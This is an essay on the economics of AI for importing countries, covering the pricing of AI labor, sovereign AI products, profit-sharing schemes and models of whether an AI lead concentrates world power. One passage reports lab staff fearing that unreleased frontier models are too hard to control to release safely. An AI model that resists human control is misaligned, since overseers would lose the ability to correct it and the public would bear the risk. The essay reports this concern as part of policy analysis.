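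He therefore wants countries to secure access to the best models, make it easier for workers to change jobs, and specialize in what will stay scarce when intelligence is cheap. A cancer drug designed by AI, for example, still has to be tested and manufactured. He points to manufacturing in Germany, Italy and Japan and to drug production in India.

This strategy secures access more than it lowers the price. Leicht accepts that importers would pay a lot for frontier AI and depend on it heavily, and he admits that the United States would have a reason to rebuild its own industry and drop its partners. A country that stopped supporting alternatives would also have less power to negotiate the price. In the bargaining table, losing the open-weight model costs the importer 1,225 a year.

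Much depends on how valuable a short lead is. Leicht says a lead of a few months may matter little if a new product takes two years to reach the market anyway, but could compound if AI also speeds up testing and production. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four scenarios, which differ in the speed of progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. Supply-chain leverage is useful in almost all of them, and most useful when progress is fast and the gap is large. A shared open-weight model would do least to limit prices in that same scenario.

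Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), by Douglas Rediker, also rejects self-sufficiency but puts more weight on keeping alternatives. Rediker proposes "modular sovereignty," in which countries keep a usable alternative for the most important parts of their AI systems and accept dependence elsewhere. They would focus on AI for factories, hospitals, ports and power grids, where local operating data and reliability can matter more than having the best model.

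Rediker and Leicht disagree most about government purchasing. EU governments and public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Rediker wants middle powers to commit part of this kind of spending to each other's AI products, much as early airline orders helped Airbus get started. Leicht sees preferences for domestic AI as the first step toward isolation. That risk is smaller if the products have to compete for the orders and private firms stay free to buy American or Chinese AI.

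### Local data centers and "sovereign AI"

A country can also try to earn money from AI by hosting the computers that run it. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank study (Lokshin 2026), models trade in computing among 85 countries. Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, because hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost and sells at similar prices everywhere. Most countries import that hardware.

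Small disadvantages can cancel out cheap electricity. A local operator whose capital costs 10 percentage points more than a large American cloud company's pays an extra $0.29 for each hour it runs a chip, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries. When Lokshin's model includes buyers' concerns about where their data goes, developing countries lose nearly all of their potential exports to rich countries. Kyrgyzstan has the lowest costs in the model but only 5 megawatts of capacity, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract much more investment despite having average costs.

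Hosting could still help in a negotiation. Leicht suggests offering American developers land, power and political support for data centers in return for guaranteed access to the models they run. The United States would lose working computers if it broke the agreement. But the host would be left with chips and no frontier model, so the threat works best if the host can legally take over the chips and run an open-weight model on them.

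Many governments instead buy "sovereign AI," which promises more domestic control. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this name. They found that these products often change how a country depends on the companies without ending the dependence. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion in revenue, and the researchers found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported such projects.

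These products can keep government records inside the country, and some give local developers access to advanced chips for the first time. A system with no outside connection can also keep running through a cutoff. But many buyers still need American chips, software and updates. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that US law still applies. OpenAI also shelved a large British data-center project on its own initiative.

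A purchased system lowers the price of AI only if it improves the buyer's alternative. The computers running a closed model locally can do this if the country owns them and has staff who can switch them to an open-weight model. The local copy of the closed model doesn't improve the alternative if its developer can end the license.

### Owning part of the developers

A country can buy shares in the companies that sell AI instead of trying to lower their prices. If AI turns out to be expensive, the country's residents will pay more as customers but also gain as shareholders. Norway's oil fund already owns small stakes in Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, and state investors from Singapore and Qatar have bought shares in Anthropic.

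Offsetting a country's whole loss by owning shares would be expensive. In the example with ten countries, each country's buyers lose 304 a year when a monopolist charges 55 instead of the cost of 10. The monopolist earns 2,025 a year, so a country would need to own 15 percent of the company to make up the loss. At FutureSearch's central estimate of Anthropic's value, about $1.1 trillion, that stake would cost $165 billion. Even owning the whole company wouldn't fully compensate the ten countries together, because part of their loss comes from tasks that nobody buys at the higher price.

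Shares in AI developers work more as insurance than as a way to capture more of the expected gains. Their price already reflects the large profits investors expect, so they do better than other investments only if profits turn out higher than that. Poor countries can't afford much of this insurance, and a shareholder without votes can't stop a developer from raising prices. The exporting state could also freeze a foreign government's shares in a conflict.

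Developers could instead promise to share very large profits. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit to donating part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year. A company might agree because the promise would cost it little unless it became extraordinarily successful. But even Nvidia earns only about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, so importers could lose a great deal before such a clause paid anything.

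A promise also has to hold after the company succeeds. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned any profit above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. A binding contract with outside beneficiaries would be harder to change, but someone would still have to decide which countries got the money. The fund that OpenAI has discussed with the US government would have a similar purpose, but it would be a public fund for Americans, so importing countries would get nothing from it.

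Importing countries may be able to discuss these questions at the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced topics don't include prices, taxes, guaranteed access or profit sharing, though importing countries could try to raise them under beneficial use. Any agreement on dividing the gains would need the consent of the United States and China, the two members with the most to lose from it.

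## Whether the gains concentrate world power

An importing country that pays a high price for AI labor loses some income each year, and how the sellers use that money can affect every later year. They can spend it on chips and research, which makes it harder for rivals to catch up. They can also buy foreign companies, land and machines that earn them more income.

### From yearly rent to ownership

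Suppose an importing economy produces 100 a year and its companies, land and machines are worth 400. Foreign AI suppliers collect a rent of 5 a year and invest all of it in these assets, which return 5 percent a year. If the suppliers also reinvest the returns and the economy doesn't grow, they own 165 after 20 years, or 41 percent of the total. Those assets earn them about 8 a year, more than the original rent, and they would keep that income even if competition then drove the rent on AI to zero. With a rent of 1 a year, they would own 8 percent after 20 years.

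In this example the country pays for AI with ownership instead of exports. Its residents can consume more at first than if they had exported goods, but they have less income later. The government can slow the process by blocking foreign takeovers or taxing the profits.

Buying most of the world this way would take far more rent than anyone in the AI industry earns today. Tom Davidson, in the Forethought essay that gave the German factory example, puts the world's productive assets at about $400 trillion. At its latest quarterly profit rate, Nvidia would need about 1,500 years to buy them. The leading developers still rely on investors to pay for much of their expansion.

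### How one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson's main argument is that if AI and robots could do all cognitive and physical work, a larger economy could grow faster than a smaller one, and its growth could keep speeding up. A country could use its output to build more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Today, extra output doesn't create extra workers in this way. The argument doesn't depend on the country buying foreign assets.

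Davidson illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

*Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years, and *k* measures how strongly size adds to growth. An economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its size. The table shows two economies that start at 60 and 40, with *k* at 0.001.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
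| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger economy's growth rate rises from 6 percent a year to 60 percent by year 15, while the smaller one's rises from 4 percent to 10 percent. If both economies instead grew at a steady 5 percent, they would reach about 125 and 83 in year 15, and the larger one would still have 60 percent of their combined output. If they kept growing at 6 and 4 percent, its share would rise to only 67 percent. Most of the change in the table therefore comes from the acceleration.

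Both economies follow the same path, with the smaller one about eight years behind. That delay matters little when growth is slow, but it matters a great deal when output doubles every year or two.

The formula would make the larger economy infinite before year 17, so growth must eventually slow. If it slowed in year 10, the larger economy would have only 69 percent of the total, and the smaller one could later catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was far ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

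### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of the whole trading group matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would start with three quarters and outgrow it. A country or group therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

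Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, and if the US economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce about 70 percent of world output. Britain's rise is weak evidence, since it took four centuries and began from a very small share.

A group of allies could pass half of world output sooner. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5 percent. But losing even Australia would put the group below half, so each member could demand a good deal for staying. Members might also worry that a smaller group would later break away and outgrow them in turn. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop its own economy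 from splitting.

No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third. In the example, the two economies would fall to 20 and 13. If nothing else changed, the leader would still reach 86 percent, but after 45 years instead of 15. Davidson expects a faster recovery, and thinks the leader could also reduce its trade gradually or threaten to stop trading unless it gets better terms.

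The result would be different if the leader lost more than the others. If its output fell by more than a third while theirs stayed the same, it would become the smaller economy and they would outgrow it. This could happen to an AI exporter that cut itself off from the foreign factories that make its chips.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can study its products, hire people who know how they work, or steal the designs. China and Japan grew quickly this way in the twentieth century. Selling AI makes copying easier, since buyers can train their own models on its output. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, helped others reproduce the method.

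In the table, copying would have to add 2 percentage points to the smaller economy's yearly growth at the start to keep the shares unchanged, and 50 points by year 15. Copying can therefore prevent a large gap much more easily than it can close one.

To stop copying, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Both companies benefit from each sale, but the buyer's country also learns something from it, which the seller has no reason to take into account. Blocking these sales makes the leading country poorer in the short run, even if it raises that country's share of world output. The US government has shut off foreign access to a model, Fable, but it restored access less than three weeks later. Davidson thinks a long and well-coordinated effort is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had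 seized power might also attempt it. He is unsure whether either would succeed.

### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might gain by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

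Davidson supposes the company starts with $1 trillion of machines that can build copies of themselves, and has nine months before it loses its lead. If the machines double every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion everyone else owns. If they double once a year, it ends up with only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally expected that soon after AI could do all human work, doubling would take about a year. He later added that the company might by then have much more capable AI, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

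A company could block the spread of its technology more easily than a country could, since it decides what to sell. But it would have to do this without its government stepping in, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene. Davidson considers the outcome plausible but unlikely.

### A model of a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models the same question but includes more of the forces that could close a gap. A leader and a follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, how much other capital they have built up. The leader begins with a temporary advantage of three months to two years, and Sytsma examines whether the gap then closes or keeps widening.

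When hardware is plentiful, the main equations are, in slightly simplified notation,

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* − *bz*.

*x* is the gap in the quality of AI and *z* is the gap in its use. Copying and catching up close the two gaps at rates *a* and *b*. β measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, for example through data and experience. ρ measures how much better AI increases use. If *a* and *b* are positive, the gap widens when

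β × ρ > *a* × *b*.

Suppose each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year if nothing else happened, so *a* and *b* are both 0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the leader pulls away. The leader also pulls away if *a* is negative, which means better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself.

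A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but the leader can use its higher income to buy more. Let μ be how strongly a gap in income adds to the gap in hardware, and let *c* be the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. If capital adjusts quickly and the other gaps tend to close, the leader pulls away when

β × μ > *a* × (*c* − μ).

With *a* and *c* at 0.2 and μ at 0.1, β needs to be only slightly above 0.2. If the leader reinvests much less, so that μ is 0.02, β would have to exceed 1.8, which is outside the range Sytsma considers. Whether a temporary lead lasts can therefore depend on how much rent the leader reinvests. An exporter that spent its AI income on consumption would be much less likely to keep its lead.

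Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the conditions favored a return to parity. In the rest, the gap tended to widen slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher in year 20.

These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on an assumption about how the quality gap changes on its own. Sytsma let that change range from a 30 percent decline to 50 percent growth per year, with every value equally likely, so the gap grew on its own in about five eighths of the simulations. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the hundredfold leads. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others, about 5 percent, produced a hundredfold lead.

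The cause of the lead also affects how well restrictions can limit it. Sytsma tested restrictions on the leader's chips and hardware investment that began once its income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold lead in 68 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it. Starting the restrictions earlier generally helped.

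The model leaves out trade in AI and market power, so the follower can't buy the leader's AI and the price of AI labor plays no role. Cheap AI imports could raise the follower's income, while a high price would send more money to the leader. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor, that it stays under human control, and that the strength of each effect never changes. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to watch, such as reinvestment and the speed of copying, than for predicting how large a lead will become.

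### Selling AI labor or keeping it

A developer may gain more by using its best models itself than by selling access to them. In the bookkeeping example, the accounting firm charges a client 150 for a set of accounts. If the firm buys the bookkeeping from abroad for 55, the country still keeps 95. If the developer instead sells finished accounts directly to the client for 140, the client saves 10, but the whole 140 goes abroad. Both the bookkeeper and the accounting firm's owner then need new work.

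Competition limits this too. If another developer sells equally good bookkeeping for 30, local firms can offer the accounts for 80 without reducing the owner's income, so the first developer can't charge more than 80. Importers lose the most when the model a developer keeps for itself is much better than any they can buy.

Scarce chips give developers another reason to keep AI labor for themselves. In the earlier shortage, there were only enough chips for 45 tasks, which sold for 55 each. If developers use 15 of the 45 for their own research, only 30 are left to sell, the price rises to 70, and buyers' gain falls from 1,013 to 450. As AI gets better at research, developers may find more uses for it that are worth more to them than customers will pay.

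Developers also have good reasons to sell access to their models. They lack most of the factories, licenses and customer relationships that finished products require, and they need revenue now to pay for compute. But a model is harder to copy if nobody outside the company can use it.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep their best models internal, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models are so hard to control. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

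The reported motive is safety, and nothing in the reporting suggests a plan to take business from customers. Some employees, though, fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

Whatever the motive, importers would lose the chance to buy the best AI labor. One idea is for companies to keep the models and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. If a company used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, anyone could use the proof, but only that company could put the model to work on another problem.

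Companies also keep models in-house for more ordinary reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

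### Why the gains may spread more widely

A lead in AI matters less if other things hold back growth. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would be less likely if developers kept the best ones for themselves.

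Medicine is one example, because AI may speed up drug discovery without speeding up clinical trials. If discovery takes three years and trials take seven, a leader whose AI makes discovery instant still needs seven years to get a drug to patients. A follower whose AI only halves the discovery time needs eight and a half, so the leader's much better AI gains it only a year and a half.

Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations or new rules could make drug testing faster. An importing country that reformed its testing first could gain more from AI than the country that developed the AI. But if the exporter reformed first, its lead would grow.

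They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research by itself. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected papers that frontier AI agents had written. AI has progressed much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check. These results are a reason to doubt that AI research is about to become fully self-reinforcing, the condition behind most of the extreme leads in Sytsma's simulations. But they are weaker evidence about the unreleased models, and Anthropic already expects AI to accelerate its progress dramatically.

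Rivalry between the United States and China also makes it harder for either to dominate. The United States produces roughly 25 percent of world output and China roughly 20 percent. Under Davidson's argument, neither can outgrow the rest of the world unless it finds partners or first uses a lead in AI to pass half of world output. Importing economies could make either less likely if they resist pressure to choose a side and continue to trade with both countries. This would keep them out of an exclusive bloc and help them copy new technology. Rivalry also gives each exporter a reason to move faster and to keep its best technology from the other.

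As in the German factory example, Davidson expects factories abroad to build most of the robots that American AI designs, even if that AI is far ahead. Those robots would help build the next generation abroad too. This would spread production widely and make the technology harder to keep secret, but it would not determine who owned the factories.

### Output, ownership and power

Suppose a German factory adds 100 in value, with 40 going to its workers and 60 to its American owner. All 100 counts as German output. If Germany taxes the profit at 30 percent, it keeps 58 and the owner gets 42. Now suppose the owner replaces the workers with robots and the whole 100 becomes profit. German output is the same, but Germany keeps only 30 and the owner gets 70. Ownership therefore matters more as AI and robots replace workers, and a country's share of world output becomes a poorer guide to its income.

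Owning the factory doesn't give the American company political control over it. Germany can raise the tax, regulate the factory or, in a serious conflict, seize it, but the American side can stop supplying the AI that runs it. A state can also have great power over importers while earning little from them, since a threat to cut off supply is strongest when AI is cheap.

A much larger economy can pay for a much larger army, but that may not be enough to control a country with nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence limits how far even a technologically powerful state can coerce a weaker one. Sytsma likewise distinguishes economic dominance from the ability to coerce others.

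AI could weaken that limit. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI might let one power disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation. In any case, most AI importers have no nuclear weapons of their own and depend on an ally to deter attacks. For many, that ally is the United States, which also sells them their AI.
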